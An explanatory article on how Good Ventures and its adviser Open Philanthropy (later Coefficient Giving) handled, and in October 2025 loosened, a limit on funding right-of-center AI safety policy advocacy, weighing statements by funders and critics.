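# Good Ventures and the funding of right-of-center AI safety policy work since 2024

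## Who decides on the grants, and what counts as right-of-center work

Good Ventures is the private foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is the largest charitable funder of AI safety, the field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophes. In June 2024, the foundation announced in *An update from Good Ventures* (2024) that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" (lines of work within its larger funding areas), but it did not list them. Critics soon claimed that right-leaning policy work was among them. Most of these critics came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose where giving does the most good, and from the rationality community, the network around the website LessWrong. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, the organization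 that advises Good Ventures, replied in November 2024. Posting as lukeprog (2024) in *lukeprog's Quick takes*, he wrote that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He called this "pretty far from" the critics' claim that the foundation avoided anything "even slightly right of center in any policy work". Good Ventures loosened the limit in October 2025.

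The quarrel is hard to follow because the people who pick the grants and the people who pay for them belong to different organizations, and because "right-of-center work" can mean at least three different things.

### From first call to payment

Tuna and Moskovitz decided early on not to hire a foundation staff. In a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research center, Tuna recalled that they worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell to create a separate project, whose research and recommendations other donors could use too. That project became Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) linked the new name to its growing work for other donors, and said it had stayed separate from Good Ventures because it hoped to do such work. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion.

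Open Philanthropy recommends grants, and the donor decides whether to fund them. This rule dates from when the project was still called GiveWell Labs and wrote that the "final call" belonged to Good Ventures. If staff thought a grant was important and Good Ventures did not, staff might approach other donors.

A Washington think tank seeking money in early 2025 to brief congressional staff about AI could not have applied to Good Ventures. *How do we decide what to fund?* explained that the foundation had no full-time employees and accepted no unsolicited requests. The think tank would have had to go through Open Philanthropy, which usually found its grantees itself and had no standard application form. Its other option was the public request for proposals that Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team had opened in 2024, the team's first.

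According to Open Philanthropy, an investigator, often the program officer for the area, would next hold a call of about an hour with the think tank. If the idea looked promising, the investigator would spend one to three months on it, asking about activities, budget and likely problems. This would take the think tank two to ten hours. The investigator would then write up the case for senior leadership, who usually decided within two weeks. Their approval, which Open Philanthropy called "conditional approval", meant that the organization would recommend the grant.

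The donor would formally enter only at this stage, when Open Philanthropy sent its recommendation to Good Ventures or another partner, such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which holds charitable accounts for donors. The partner would do a legal check and decide whether to pay. This took a few weeks for a simple grant to an American charity, but could take months if the grant involved lobbying. After payment, the investigator would check in about twice a year and, near the end of the grant, open a new investigation if the think tank was eligible for renewal. A funder can therefore let a grant run out and stop supporting a group without announcing it.

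The current version, set out in Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, adds an early check. Before asking for detailed information, the investigator normally writes a short note to senior staff to find out whether they are interested.

Good Ventures makes the final decision on these grants and rarely rejects one. By early 2025 Open Philanthropy had recommended more than 3,500 grants to its funding partners, and the partners had paid over 99.5% of them. Most of the exceptions were grants that the grantee had called off. The low rejection rate probably means that Good Ventures' preferences take effect much earlier, rather than that it has no strong preferences. An investigator who knows that the foundation won't fund a certain kind of group has little reason to spend three months preparing a recommendation to fund one. Muehlhauser's account fits this explanation. He says Good Ventures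 had "indicated" its view to Open Philanthropy "some time ago", which sounds like general guidance rather than a veto on a particular proposal.

Refusals of this sort leave almost no public trace. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* describes a procedure that begins once staff have approved a grant, so a proposal dropped in the first month never gets a page. The grants database also generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures, as chief executive Alexander Berger acknowledged in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger 2025). If Open Philanthropy had steered a conservative group to another donor and that donor had paid, the database would most likely have shown nothing, just as if everyone had turned the group down.

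Groups that believe a funder dislikes a kind of work may also never ask for money to do it. They may avoid the work for fear of losing funding, though nobody has told them to. Grant records cannot show this chilling effect.

### Who said no?

If the think tank gets no grant, the investigator may have found the plan weak, or may have liked it when senior staff did not. It is also possible that everyone at Open Philanthropy liked it, but Good Ventures had already ruled out groups of that kind and the other donors were not interested. People would ordinarily describe all three cases as "Open Philanthropy rejected it", although only the last has anything to do with Good Ventures' attitude to the political right.

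Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind LessWrong and was one of the main critics, proposed in the November 2024 thread that people stop using the phrase "OP is funding X". He argued that the phrase had done little harm in the past, because Good Ventures approved nearly everything that Open Philanthropy sent it. If Open Philanthropy didn't recommend a proposal, one could roughly assume that most of its staff did not rate it above the grants they did recommend. Muehlhauser agreed about dropping the phrase and said that his team was already doing so, but he rejected Habryka's account of the past. He wrote that staff had always disagreed about which grants were good enough and had never settled the matter by majority vote. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy employees had told him otherwise until late 2023.

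An older rule of the organization gives Muehlhauser some support. Coefficient Giving's *Our Grantmaking So Far* describes a "50/40/10 rule", under which senior staff had to be on board with at least half of a program officer's grantmaking and able to imagine agreeing with at least 90% if they knew more. They might have found up to a tenth unconvincing and let it through anyway, so recommendations did not wholly reflect one person's views. But Habryka's complaint is about grants that did not go ahead, which the rule does not cover.

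Tuna co-founded Good Ventures, the donor, and also chaired Open Philanthropy, its adviser, so Open Philanthropy's staff did not have to guess the foundation's wishes from the grant paperwork it returned.

Muehlhauser said that Open Philanthropy also regularly advised more than 20 other donors on global catastrophic risks (GCR), its term for an area that includes dangers from advanced AI and pandemics. Those donors declined most of its recommendations, he said, but in aggregate the recommendations often led to the recommended group getting funded. Berger wrote in March 2025 that it was "increasingly incorrect" to think of Open Philanthropy as a single funder making decisions from the top down.

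### How much money is at stake

In 2023 Good Ventures paid out $575 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendations and only about $4 million on projects it had picked in other ways. Granted AI, a site that compiles data on foundations, lists a reported figure of $593 million for 2024. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says the organization directed over $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, which leaves roughly $800 million from the foundation. The total for 2026 may be far higher, since Coefficient announced a $1 billion gift to GiveWell alone on July 23 (*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, 2026).

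Most of this money goes to malaria prevention, farm animal welfare, scientific research and other causes unrelated to AI. But the AI funding is growing quickly. Coefficient Giving reports that its grants for technical AI safety research, which don't include policy work, rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

Good Ventures has so much influence because there has been little other money for AI safety. Benjamin Todd, a writer on effective altruism who helped to recommend grants for another AI safety funder, estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* (December 2024) that more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures. He wrote that the foundation often provided 80% of the funding of a group it supported.

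More recent figures are for Coefficient as a whole. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's donors, lists $400 million from Coefficient in 2025, or roughly 70% of all the giving in its table. For 2026 it forecasts $1 billion from Coefficient, but a smaller share of the listed total, a little under 60%, because several other funders are growing even faster. These numbers are rough because many entries are estimates, some money appears in two rows, and the 2025 figure leaves out grants that Coefficient did not publish.

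Habryka said that at least 95% of the money Open Philanthropy steered was really Good Ventures' own. Muehlhauser denied this, particularly for his AI policy team. Berger later said that other donors provided about 15% of the funds Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, which seems to contradict Habryka's number. But Habryka was excluding money that donors would have given anyway, and a single pooled fund against lead poisoning probably accounts for much of the 15%. Neither side gave a figure for AI policy, though Habryka conceded that Good Ventures' share there could be "substantially lower".

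### Three meanings of "right-of-center work"

A grant to an organization on the political right ties the donor's name to an institution with conservative positions on many other subjects. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a technology policy think tank, is generally placed on the right. Todd named an FAI project led by the economist Sam Hammond among those that could use more money for their AI fellowships. In the same post, he listed kinds of work that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding, including many Republican-leaning think tanks such as FAI, though he noted that the categories were his own and not the foundation's.

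Conservative-facing work is policy work that tries to persuade or inform conservatives and Republicans, and anyone can do it. The clearest example comes from animal welfare. Lewis Bollard leads grantmaking on farm animals at Open Philanthropy, which is not a conservative organization. In 2024, he went on the podcast of the Republican politician Vivek Ramaswamy to discuss factory farming and the conservative case for animal rights.

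Bipartisan groups, such as the Horizon Institute for Public Service, work with both parties without identifying with either. Horizon places people with technical expertise in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and its fellows routinely work with Republicans. Good Ventures paid the institute $11.8 million in 2023, according to the grant data site Grantable.

In November 2024, Habryka wrote that Good Ventures had "a very limited appetite for grants to right-of-center organizations", and that this discouraged founders from working with the right. Muehlhauser replied that the foundation "can and does directly fund" plenty of work that engages with the right, and gave Horizon's fellows as his example. Both statements can be true, because a foundation can fund Horizon while refusing every organization on the right. Funding for Horizon therefore doesn't show that FAI could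 get a grant, and a refusal to FAI would not show that Good Ventures wanted its grantees to stay away from Republicans. The payment recorded for Horizon predates the June 2024 announcement, so Muehlhauser's statement is the only evidence here that the foundation was still funding such work afterwards.

AI policy groups need Republican support because a federal bill has to pass both houses of Congress, it usually needs 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and the president can veto it. The majority party also chairs the committees that decide which bills move. When Muehlhauser was writing, Republicans had just won the presidency and both chambers. But he described most people in the AI policy field as personally left-of-center, with more contacts on that side, which is why he called work aimed at conservatives "especially urgent and neglected".

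Bipartisan groups can supply some of that access, but probably not all of it. A conservative legislator may give more weight to advice from an organization on the same side, and may also ask who funds it. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that money is less interchangeable in policy than in, say, delivering medicine, because a group's funders affect its standing, and that right-of-center groups benefit from funders who are recognizably right-of-center. Moskovitz is not such a funder, since he is a major donor to Democrats.

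A foundation in Good Ventures' position could decline a conservative group either because it doesn't want to support the group or because it thinks its money would harm the group. Muehlhauser's phrase about not being "the right funder" fits either reason. He added that the boundaries were "somewhat fuzzy" and might shift. Another forum user, David Mathers, asked him which kinds of advocacy he meant but got no answer in the thread.

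## What Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy said

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced in *An update from Good Ventures* that it would withdraw from "a handful of sub-causes". The three-paragraph statement did not mention politics. It said the sub-causes accounted for less than 5% of the foundation's annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area, and that no whole program would close. By default, the foundation would also stay out of new causes for the near future, but it would generally keep increasing its spending in the areas it already supported. It had already told the grantees who would be affected immediately. It apologized to them and said that the decision did not reflect the value of their work.

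Good Ventures gave its leaders' limited attention as the reason. It had expanded quickly over the previous couple of years to reach a "spend-down" rate of giving, at which it would eventually give all its money away. Each new cause and sub-cause took significant time and energy from its leaders, which they had not planned for. They now wanted to support fewer strategies and to feel "more bought in" to each. So they lacked conviction about some of the work as well as time for it, and either could have ruled out a conservative policy group.

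### What the percentages leave open

Good Ventures paid out $575 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendations in 2023, and 5% of that, about $29 million, is a rough ceiling for all the exits together. But a small share of a large budget can be all the money in a narrow field. If Good Ventures paid out $100 million a year in a focus area and $3 million of it went to conservative policy groups, it could drop all of those groups and stay far below its 10% figure.

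The percentages also cover only work that the foundation was already funding, so a decision never to start funding a certain kind of group would not count toward the 5%.

Open Philanthropy's one public example was a topic of this sort, research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration. On June 14, Berger (2024), in *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*, shared the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and added that his staff had been interested in exploring this research but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it. He invited other donors to get in touch about it.

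Berger also wrote that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for any grant that might take up the foundation's limited attention. This could have affected right-of-center policy work even if it wasn't on any list of areas to exit. Moskovitz gives heavily to Democrats, and a program officer might reasonably expect him to have questions about a grant to a conservative think tank.

Good Ventures said explicitly that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision. A forum user asked Berger whether this meant Open Philanthropy could no longer do what it thought most effective. He replied that staff had never been able to make grants entirely on their own authority and would now face somewhat more constraints. He thought they would disagree about how harmful those constraints were. But he confirmed that Good Ventures had not been deferring to Open Philanthropy's view of the benefits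 and drawbacks.

He described the field's reliance on one funder as a "structural risk", especially in global catastrophic risks, and said the cuts had sped up Open Philanthropy's plans to advise other philanthropists. Some readers thought the announcement meant that Open Philanthropy itself was abandoning the dropped areas. He replied that it was still open to working on them with a new funder.

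Several forum users asked for the full list of sub-causes so that other donors and people planning new organizations could see where money would now be short. Neither organization published one. *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a LessWrong discussion from the following year, contains Moskovitz's explanation that "additional information is used as additional attack surface area". He clarified that he meant attacks from effective altruists, because people in the movement wanted to debate exactly where the borders lay.

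That is an understandable reason for keeping quiet, but a founder planning a conservative AI policy group in the summer of 2024 could have read everything the foundation had published about the cuts and found no reason to think they applied to her.

### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz spent hours answering critics in the forum thread under Berger's post. He had deleted his account by the following April, when Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode with Habryka, came out. The forum now lists his comments as anonymous, along with some by other people. Earlier copies of his profile identify many of his comments, and others are identifiable because users quoted him by name or he was plainly speaking for the foundation.

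He explained the exits in general in these comments and did not single out right-of-center policy work. But the comments are still the fullest account of how he thought about grants he did not want to make.

The main constraint was Moskovitz's energy rather than money. He wrote that he spent some energy on nearly every cause the foundation supported, and that it was harder to find when he lacked conviction. He gave the example of insect welfare, which he had been thinking about for a long time. He thought he might yet be persuaded, but he would much prefer that somebody who felt strongly about it took over. The sums were small, but the number of small areas like it kept growing, and he had deferred to other people's judgment on them "until it became too much".

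Moskovitz also said the foundation had chosen what to drop by looking for areas that combined "low conviction" with the "highest pain potential". Under this rule, he could keep a cause that met only one of the two criteria. Right-of-center AI policy work would have been at risk if he both doubted its value and expected it to be painful, but he never said in the thread that he did.

The forum comment that comes closest to party politics concerns Moskovitz's own political giving. He mentioned "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work", which he called a stressful side hustle and arguably not part of effective altruism at all. He wrote this in an election year and did not say whose retribution he feared. He gave it as an example of a burden he did have the conviction to bear, unlike that of funding insect welfare. At most, the remark shows that politics was already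 using up some of the tolerance for stress that he said was in short supply, not that he saw this as a reason to keep away from the right.

He felt responsible for what his money funded, including things that happened well after the grant. "I do want agency over our grants," he wrote. He did not want to find out again that he had paid to give a platform to somebody he personally loathed.

One forum user suggested that Good Ventures give a large lump sum to an independent organization, which would then make the controversial grants. Moskovitz replied that he had once proposed the same thing, but his team had told him it was naive to expect critics to accept that excuse, because people would hold Good Ventures responsible no matter who chose the grants. He thought his team was right, and gave the example of a grant that had linked him, in San Francisco, to a prosecutor he had not voted for.

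An independent intermediary would be an obvious way for a Democratic donor to support right-of-center work. A conservative-run fund could choose the groups and make the grants in its own name. But if Moskovitz believed that the public would trace the money back to him anyway, such a fund would have protected him very little. He said that the foundation might return to the idea in some years if it proved impossible to attract other large donors.

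Moskovitz said he wanted those donors. Before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, gave to many of the same causes, and Moskovitz recalled feeling that the movement was gaining a plurality of funders. After the collapse, he became "quite fixated" on the problem. He also offered to leave Open Philanthropy's board, though he said his vote there did not give him control. In his view, his apparent power came from the lack of other funders for the "weird" work.

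On this account, when he did not want to support a cause, the best outcome was for someone else to fund it. Muehlhauser's later statement that Good Ventures was not "the right funder" fits that attitude, which does not help groups that have no other funder.

### Was it "PR risk"?

The argument about reputation began with Habryka. He suggested that "limited capacity" was a euphemism and that Moskovitz and Tuna did not think the dropped areas were valuable. He also guessed that they had strong opinions about work that damaged their public reputation or was "weird" in a way that might cause them more problems.

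Moskovitz rejected the charge of euphemism and said he generally believed the areas were all valuable, at least in expectation. He called the guess about reputation and weirdness "basically right", but added that the harm fell on the effective altruism brand as well as his family. Work on digital minds, for instance, might lead people to think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious and turning on us, as in the *Terminator* films, when he thought AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways.

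He objected when other users began to sum up his position as "PR risk". He said he had agreed with Habryka's words about other costs because he took them to go beyond reputation. He then added a note to his original comment withdrawing that agreement, and asked people to quote him rather than paraphrase. In comments that a participant in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* later collected, he listed "energy, attention, stress, political influence" as resources more finite than capital.

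The objection is partly fair, because deciding whether to back an insect charity takes time even if no journalist hears of it. But his digital minds example was about public perception, and he never denied that reputation was one of his concerns. In one of the collected comments, he said he could not divorce himself from responsibility for grantees, "reputationally or otherwise". He also complained that outsiders kept associating him with Bankman-Fried's worldview, although FTX had been a separate funder.

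People still disagreed about this in 2025. One commenter on LessWrong thought that the reputation summary lost important nuance, mostly in a way that made Moskovitz look bad. Another replied that Moskovitz had confirmed its broad outline and was only uncomfortable with its implications. A third suggested that Moskovitz cared less about reputation itself than about what a good one provides, such as political influence and freedom from distracting fights. This last reading explains more of what he wrote than the others do, including why he listed political influence as a scarce resource.

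Moskovitz's main reason for a refusal affects what a conservative group could have done about it. If he mainly feared the association, better research or more experienced staff would not have helped, and the group would have needed a different donor. If he mainly lacked the time to find out which conservative groups he could stand behind, a trusted adviser might have persuaded him. But Moskovitz said that he had disagreed with the outcomes of past grants too often to trust by default, and that he did not sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgment either. He had first tried to deal with problem grants individually, but he said this failed because his impressions at the time of a grant did not predict its outcome well enough, so he turned to broader rules.

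A broad rule saves time, but it excludes good projects along with bad ones. The limit Muehlhauser later described sounds like such a rule, although nobody at either organization has confirmed that it came from the same exercise.

Moskovitz also conceded, based on Habryka's reading of how people felt, that there was "empirically a chilling effect" from his decisions. He said he had not intended it and would try to mitigate it. He seems to have meant an effect on Open Philanthropy's own employees, since he had just been discussing them and went on to note that he didn't work out of its office. The concession makes it more believable that staff held back proposals they expected him to dislike. It is weak evidence about how policy groups behaved, though critics could easily read it as an admission that grantees were avoiding conservatives.

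### Muehlhauser confirms a limit

Muehlhauser wrote his post of November 14, 2024, five months after the announcement, to correct what he considered misconceptions about Open Philanthropy's work on global catastrophic risks. He said that reducing AI risk through public policy was not inherently a liberal or a conservative goal, and that almost all the American work Open Philanthropy funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan. He added that Open Philanthropy regularly recommended right-of-center opportunities "to several funders".

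He did not say whether Good Ventures was one of them. Elsewhere in the post, he described it as one of the most open and flexible AI funders that Open Philanthropy advised. A reader could easily have concluded that Good Ventures had no particular objection to right-of-center work.

Within hours, a forum user called Jason noticed that the post didn't say whether Open Philanthropy felt able to recommend such work to Good Ventures. He wrote that if it did, he would be somewhat surprised that such a well-written post left this out. He did not blame the foundation for declining to fund things that conflict with its values, but he thought a funder of this size should be quite open about what it would not support, because other people plan around it. For example, someone who cares about a neglected kind of policy work and learns that the main funder won't support it might take a well-paid job and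 donate to that work instead of trying to do it.

Muehlhauser replied on November 19 and confirmed the limit on "some kinds" of right-of-center advocacy. He said Open Philanthropy took such proposals to other donors. He also said the limit shouldn't change anyone's plans much, because he thought good projects were scarcer than money.

Muehlhauser's admission is strong evidence that a limit existed. He worked on these grants and would have known about it, and he had no obvious reason to invent a restriction that made his largest funding partner look less open than his own post had suggested. His denial that the limit was as broad as critics claimed deserves less weight, because he had an interest in playing it down and gave no examples of what it did and didn't cover. The denial still counts for something because, unlike most of the critics, he had seen the foundation's guidance.

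#### What he left unspecified

He said only that the limit dated from "some time ago". Good Ventures might have set it before June 2024, as part of that month's cuts, or in the months after. If it was part of the June cuts and was an exit, some right-of-center groups lost existing funding, and the 5% and 10% ceilings apply to them. If Good Ventures set it separately, or as a limit on new grants, the ceilings don't indicate its size, and there may have been no grantee to drop.

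In the same post, Muehlhauser wrote that over the past year Open Philanthropy had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors to organizations working on global catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had "recently exited". So Good Ventures had stopped funding some groups in this area, but he did not name them, and their politics may have had nothing to do with the decision.

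The word "advocacy" might also have narrowed the limit. In policy work it often means pressing for particular laws or decisions, rather than doing research or training staff. If Muehlhauser chose the word carefully, a conservative think tank could still have received Good Ventures money for, say, a study of AI security, but not for a campaign to pass a bill. But he may have used it loosely, since in the same comment he wrote of right-of-center "policy opportunities" and of starting a right-of-center "policy group", apparently meaning the same kind of work.

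A little over an hour after Muehlhauser's last reply of November 19, David Mathers asked which kinds the limit covered. Muehlhauser didn't answer. That isn't much evidence of concealment, since he had warned in his original post that he would have little time for comments. But he did return to the thread in January 2025, to list examples of Open Philanthropy staff and grantees criticizing AI companies, and he still didn't answer Mathers.

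He suggested that groups that were unsure apply to Open Philanthropy's public request for proposals even if they weren't a fit for Good Ventures. If the opportunity was strong, his team would recommend it to another funder. A right-of-center founder could therefore send in an application, but she still wouldn't know whether the field's largest donor would consider it, which she would have wanted to know before leaving a job to start an organization.

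### The limit loosens in October 2025

According to Aceso Under Glass, Open Philanthropy was invited in the spring of 2025 to record its own episode of the podcast on which Habryka had criticized it. It declined but sent a written response, which the hosts read aloud at the end of Habryka's episode.

On October 1, 2025, Berger wrote in a comment under his June 2024 post that Good Ventures was now open to supporting work on digital minds that Open Philanthropy recommended. It was also open to considering "a wider range of recommendations in right-of-center AI policy" and in a couple of smaller areas, such as research on the long-run future. For now, it would judge these proposals case by case. Berger hoped to develop clearer parameters over time and then share more.

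Berger's wording partly supports both sides. "Wider" most naturally implies that the foundation had been considering a narrower range, so he seems to agree with Muehlhauser that Good Ventures had not ruled out all right-of-center AI policy work. But it also suggests that the earlier limit was more than trivial and was still in force when the range widened. Some restriction apparently lasted until the autumn of 2025, most of a year after Muehlhauser wrote that the boundaries might shift.

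The update also gives a little evidence about when the limit began. Berger mentioned right-of-center policy alongside digital minds, the one topic he had named in June 2024, and posted the news in the old thread about the June cuts. This suggests that Open Philanthropy saw the limit as part of the same set of restrictions. It is the best evidence from the funder's side for the critics' view that right-leaning policy work was among the areas Good Ventures turned away from that summer. But the evidence is circumstantial, because Berger may have used the old thread simply because people interested in the foundation's limits were likely to look there.

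He said Good Ventures was open to "supporting" work on digital minds, and Open Philanthropy was already considering a public call for applications for such work. Good Ventures was only open to "considering" more proposals for right-of-center policy work, one at a time. It had not promised to fund any of them or set aside a budget.

The change could still have been important for an Open Philanthropy investigator. Under a general limit, she could rule out a group by its type before the first call, but case-by-case review gave her a reason to look into a promising conservative group and propose it to Good Ventures. It also made the foundation's decision harder to predict, so she might spend months on a proposal that Good Ventures then refused.

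Individual review takes more of the leaders' time, which the foundation had said in June 2024 that it lacked. By the autumn of 2025, either its leaders had more time or they had decided that the subject deserved it. Berger did not say what had changed. Republicans had controlled the White House and Congress since January 2025, but neither organization gave that as the reason.

Berger wrote that he did not think the change was "a huge update" in practice, because Open Philanthropy was increasingly working with other donors. He said it wanted to hear about promising opportunities whether or not they suited Good Ventures, and expected to be able to find money for the best of them. Twelve days later, a forum user reposted the comment for people who had missed it.

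Open Philanthropy kept looking for other donors after the limit had loosened. Its November 6 newsletter highlighted *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, an essay by Berger and Liz Givens, Open Philanthropy's director of partnerships (Open Philanthropy, 2025). By then Good Ventures was willing to consider more right-of-center groups, while Open Philanthropy, its adviser, was telling other philanthropists that some of those groups would do better with money from another funder.

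As of early October 2026, a year after Berger's comment, neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving appears to have published the clearer parameters he hoped for. A conservative group that wants to know whether it is eligible still has to ask Coefficient's staff, who may have to ask Good Ventures.

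## What critics and grantees reported

The claim that Muehlhauser disputed in November 2024 came from Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong. In a comment on that site before the presidential election, Habryka wrote that Open Philanthropy did not want to fund anything "even slightly right of center in any policy work". He blamed Moskovitz, who he said was very active in the Democratic Party and wanted no affiliation with anything "right-coded". He warned that a policy group that tried to engage with people on the right "might just lose all of their funding". He also thought Open Philanthropy could say little about these limits because it worried that discussing them would make people annoyed with Moskovitz.

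Habryka began the comment by saying that he was speculating. He said he was confident of the broad trends but more likely to be wrong here than on subjects with more straightforward evidence. He had pieced together the claim about right-of-center work "from various things I have heard".

### Lightcone's own loss

Habryka wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that Open Philanthropy had cut its funding for everything Lightcone did apart from LessWrong. He said this was a large part of why he stopped working on Lightspeed Grants, a project meant to help more donors give to important causes. In the later LessWrong comment, he wrote that Lightcone could not get Open Philanthropy funding at all.

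Lightcone is part of the rationality community, not a conservative policy group, and Moskovitz objected to that community for reasons that had little to do with Republican policy. When a forum user asked which fringe opinions he had in mind, he replied that rationalists were the force that "actively makes room for it", and that he could control whether he fueled it. Austin, a forum user involved in the prediction market Manifold, thought the dislike was partly political. He wrote in the discussion that Tremlett (2024) started with *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* that Moskovitz and his advisers disliked the rationalist brand because it attracted right-coded people.

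Lightcone's loss of funding is good evidence that Good Ventures would drop a group over the people it associated with, but weaker evidence that it would refuse to fund a conservative think tank. A donor who objects to a speaker at a rationalist conference might still pay a Republican economist to study export controls on computer chips.

The loss also gave Habryka a grievance. He told Moskovitz that he had great respect for many people at Open Philanthropy, but also "many hard feelings and grievances", and that he thought Moskovitz was doing "pretty huge harm for the world". He therefore had reason to assume the worst about an unexplained refusal.

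### What staff told him

Habryka heard about other refusals from people who worked at Open Philanthropy or close to it. He never named them, but he clearly had access. Moskovitz wrote that Habryka's reading of what staff felt and believed was "superior to my own".

The best-supported account Habryka heard was about groups that worked in several areas. He said several Open Philanthropy employees had confirmed that the policy announced in June 2024 was "more like a blacklist", so a group that did any work in certain areas could hardly get funding for anything, with occasional exceptions if that work was a small part of what it did. A reader of the announcement could reasonably have assumed that a group active in one of the dropped sub-causes could still get money for its other work. When Habryka put a similar description of the policy to Moskovitz, Moskovitz did not dispute it and replied that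 "broad strokes were pragmatically needed". Habryka thanked him for the clarification and said he would not call the original announcement a lie, though it could have explained the policy better.

The donor's reply supports Habryka's account of how the exclusions worked. But the groups Habryka named as victims were Lightcone, the student programs SPARC and ESPR, and some Czech organizations, all connected to the rationality community. He named no policy group that had lost all its funding for talking to Republicans.

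Habryka conceded that at least one such group had been safe so far. When a LessWrong commenter asked about the Horizon Institute, he agreed that Open Philanthropy funded explicitly bipartisan work and did not require its grantees to have ties to the left. He thought many Open Philanthropy staff would love to fund more organizations on the right, but that constraints from Moskovitz mostly stopped them.

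He still considered Horizon's position fragile, though he believed that its professional image and its habit of making no public statements also protected it. He thought there was a decent chance that a former fellow who became a prominent Republican and publicly credited the institute would put its funding at risk, and he did not think the same was true on the left. He was making a prediction and cited no group that this had happened to. It was also considerably narrower than his original warning, that a group could lose everything for wanting to engage with the right. He now saw the danger as mainly to groups that the public came to associate with the right.

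### What he inferred

Habryka's explanation for the limit is mostly inference. He said Moskovitz gave $24 million to Joe Biden in 2020, which makes a partisan motive plausible but doesn't show that it decided any grant. Habryka later said that Moskovitz had made "relatively concrete statements" to this effect, but he didn't quote any.

David Mathers, who had also questioned Muehlhauser, thought Good Ventures' motive mattered. He had no problem with it refusing to fund right-wing ideas it considered bad. He would find it "a lot dodgier" if Moskovitz was turning down work he had no objection to, only to keep his influence with important Democrats. Mathers suspected something like this but offered no evidence, and he allowed that the reason might be something else, such as a real disagreement over research on enhancing human intelligence.

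Other parts of the LessWrong comment were guesses. Habryka wrote that it "wouldn't surprise" him very much if Open Philanthropy cut off a global health charity whose chief executive endorsed Donald Trump. He gave no example, and he thought the problem was less severe in global health than in AI safety.

Habryka also made broad claims that he had to qualify. He wrote that he could think of nobody who had helped create the field of AI safety and could still get Open Philanthropy funding. One reader called this "obviously false" because several such people worked at AI companies or in government and did not need a grant. Habryka soon accepted that the researcher Carl Shulman was probably a counterexample. He also wrote that the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research center, could not get Open Philanthropy funding. Another reader objected that Open Philanthropy had given it £13.3 million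 in 2018, and Habryka explained that he meant Open Philanthropy at the time he was writing.

He knew individual grants well but not perfectly. In January 2025, in a comment on a post by Muehlhauser (username lukeprog), he questioned a list of grantees who had criticized AI companies. He was right that Open Philanthropy had never funded Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, and Muehlhauser corrected the list. He was wrong about the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had funded in 2022.

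He also admitted to lukeprog that he had "much less visibility" into AI governance and policy than into Open Philanthropy's work as a whole. He was estimating Good Ventures' share of the money, but the caveat applies equally to his claims about conservative groups. The staff who talked to him may have known about Lightcone and groups close to it, but not necessarily followed proposals from Washington think tanks.

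A second critic, a LessWrong commenter with no obvious grievance over Lightcone, reported having a "pretty different lens" from Habryka's and was mostly comfortable with Open Philanthropy dropping parts of the rationality community. But the commenter agreed that refusing right-coded work was bad, and said that many of the bipartisan projects Open Philanthropy funded were "quite left-coded". As a rough test, the commenter suggested asking how many of a group's employees were Republicans, because a staff that was 90% Democratic might have few Republican contacts and little understanding of the party's views.

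The commenter also reported seeing Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain several efforts to explain AI risk to policymakers. This account is firsthand, but it concerns people Open Philanthropy apparently thought too inexperienced, regardless of their politics. The commenter agreed with Habryka about the refusal to fund the right but described no separate source.

### "This is false"

Austin reposted part of Habryka's comment in Tremlett's thread on November 6, 2024. The next day Zachary Robinson, who led the Centre for Effective Altruism and had worked at Open Philanthropy, quoted the sentence about right-of-center work and replied only, "This is false." He did not quote Habryka's words about having pieced it together.

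Robinson may well have known, but he did not say whether he had spoken to anyone at Open Philanthropy about it or was relying on his memory of working there. Austin thanked him, said he had assumed Habryka was exaggerating somewhat, and asked for examples of right-of-center policy work that Open Philanthropy had funded.

Max Nadeau, another forum user, offered a counterexample. Open Philanthropy's page on foreign aid policy mentioned Civita, a Norwegian think tank that discussed development policy with conservative lawmakers. Habryka's sentence covered "any policy work", so Civita disproved it if taken literally. Habryka answered that he had obviously meant American politics, where a Norwegian think tank plays no part and "right of center" means something else. That reply is fair given the reason he had offered, which was the donor's concern about his standing with Democrats, because a grant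 to a Norwegian think tank would be unlikely to hurt that standing. Habryka also reported that a chatbot had checked the 2024 grants and found no American example.

He was angrier about Robinson's three words. He said he had explained his reasons at length, and then someone senior had contradicted him "arguing purely from authority". He asked for evidence, or at least some indication of how Robinson knew.

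Habryka then wrote out what he thought Robinson should have said. His version said that Open Philanthropy had become much more hesitant to fund right-leaning political organizations, but that it was too strong to say it would fund nothing close to the right. It also described a large left-leaning bias that staff would overcome in many cases if a project looked good enough by their own values and Moskovitz's. Habryka said he was "pretty sure" Robinson believed something like this.

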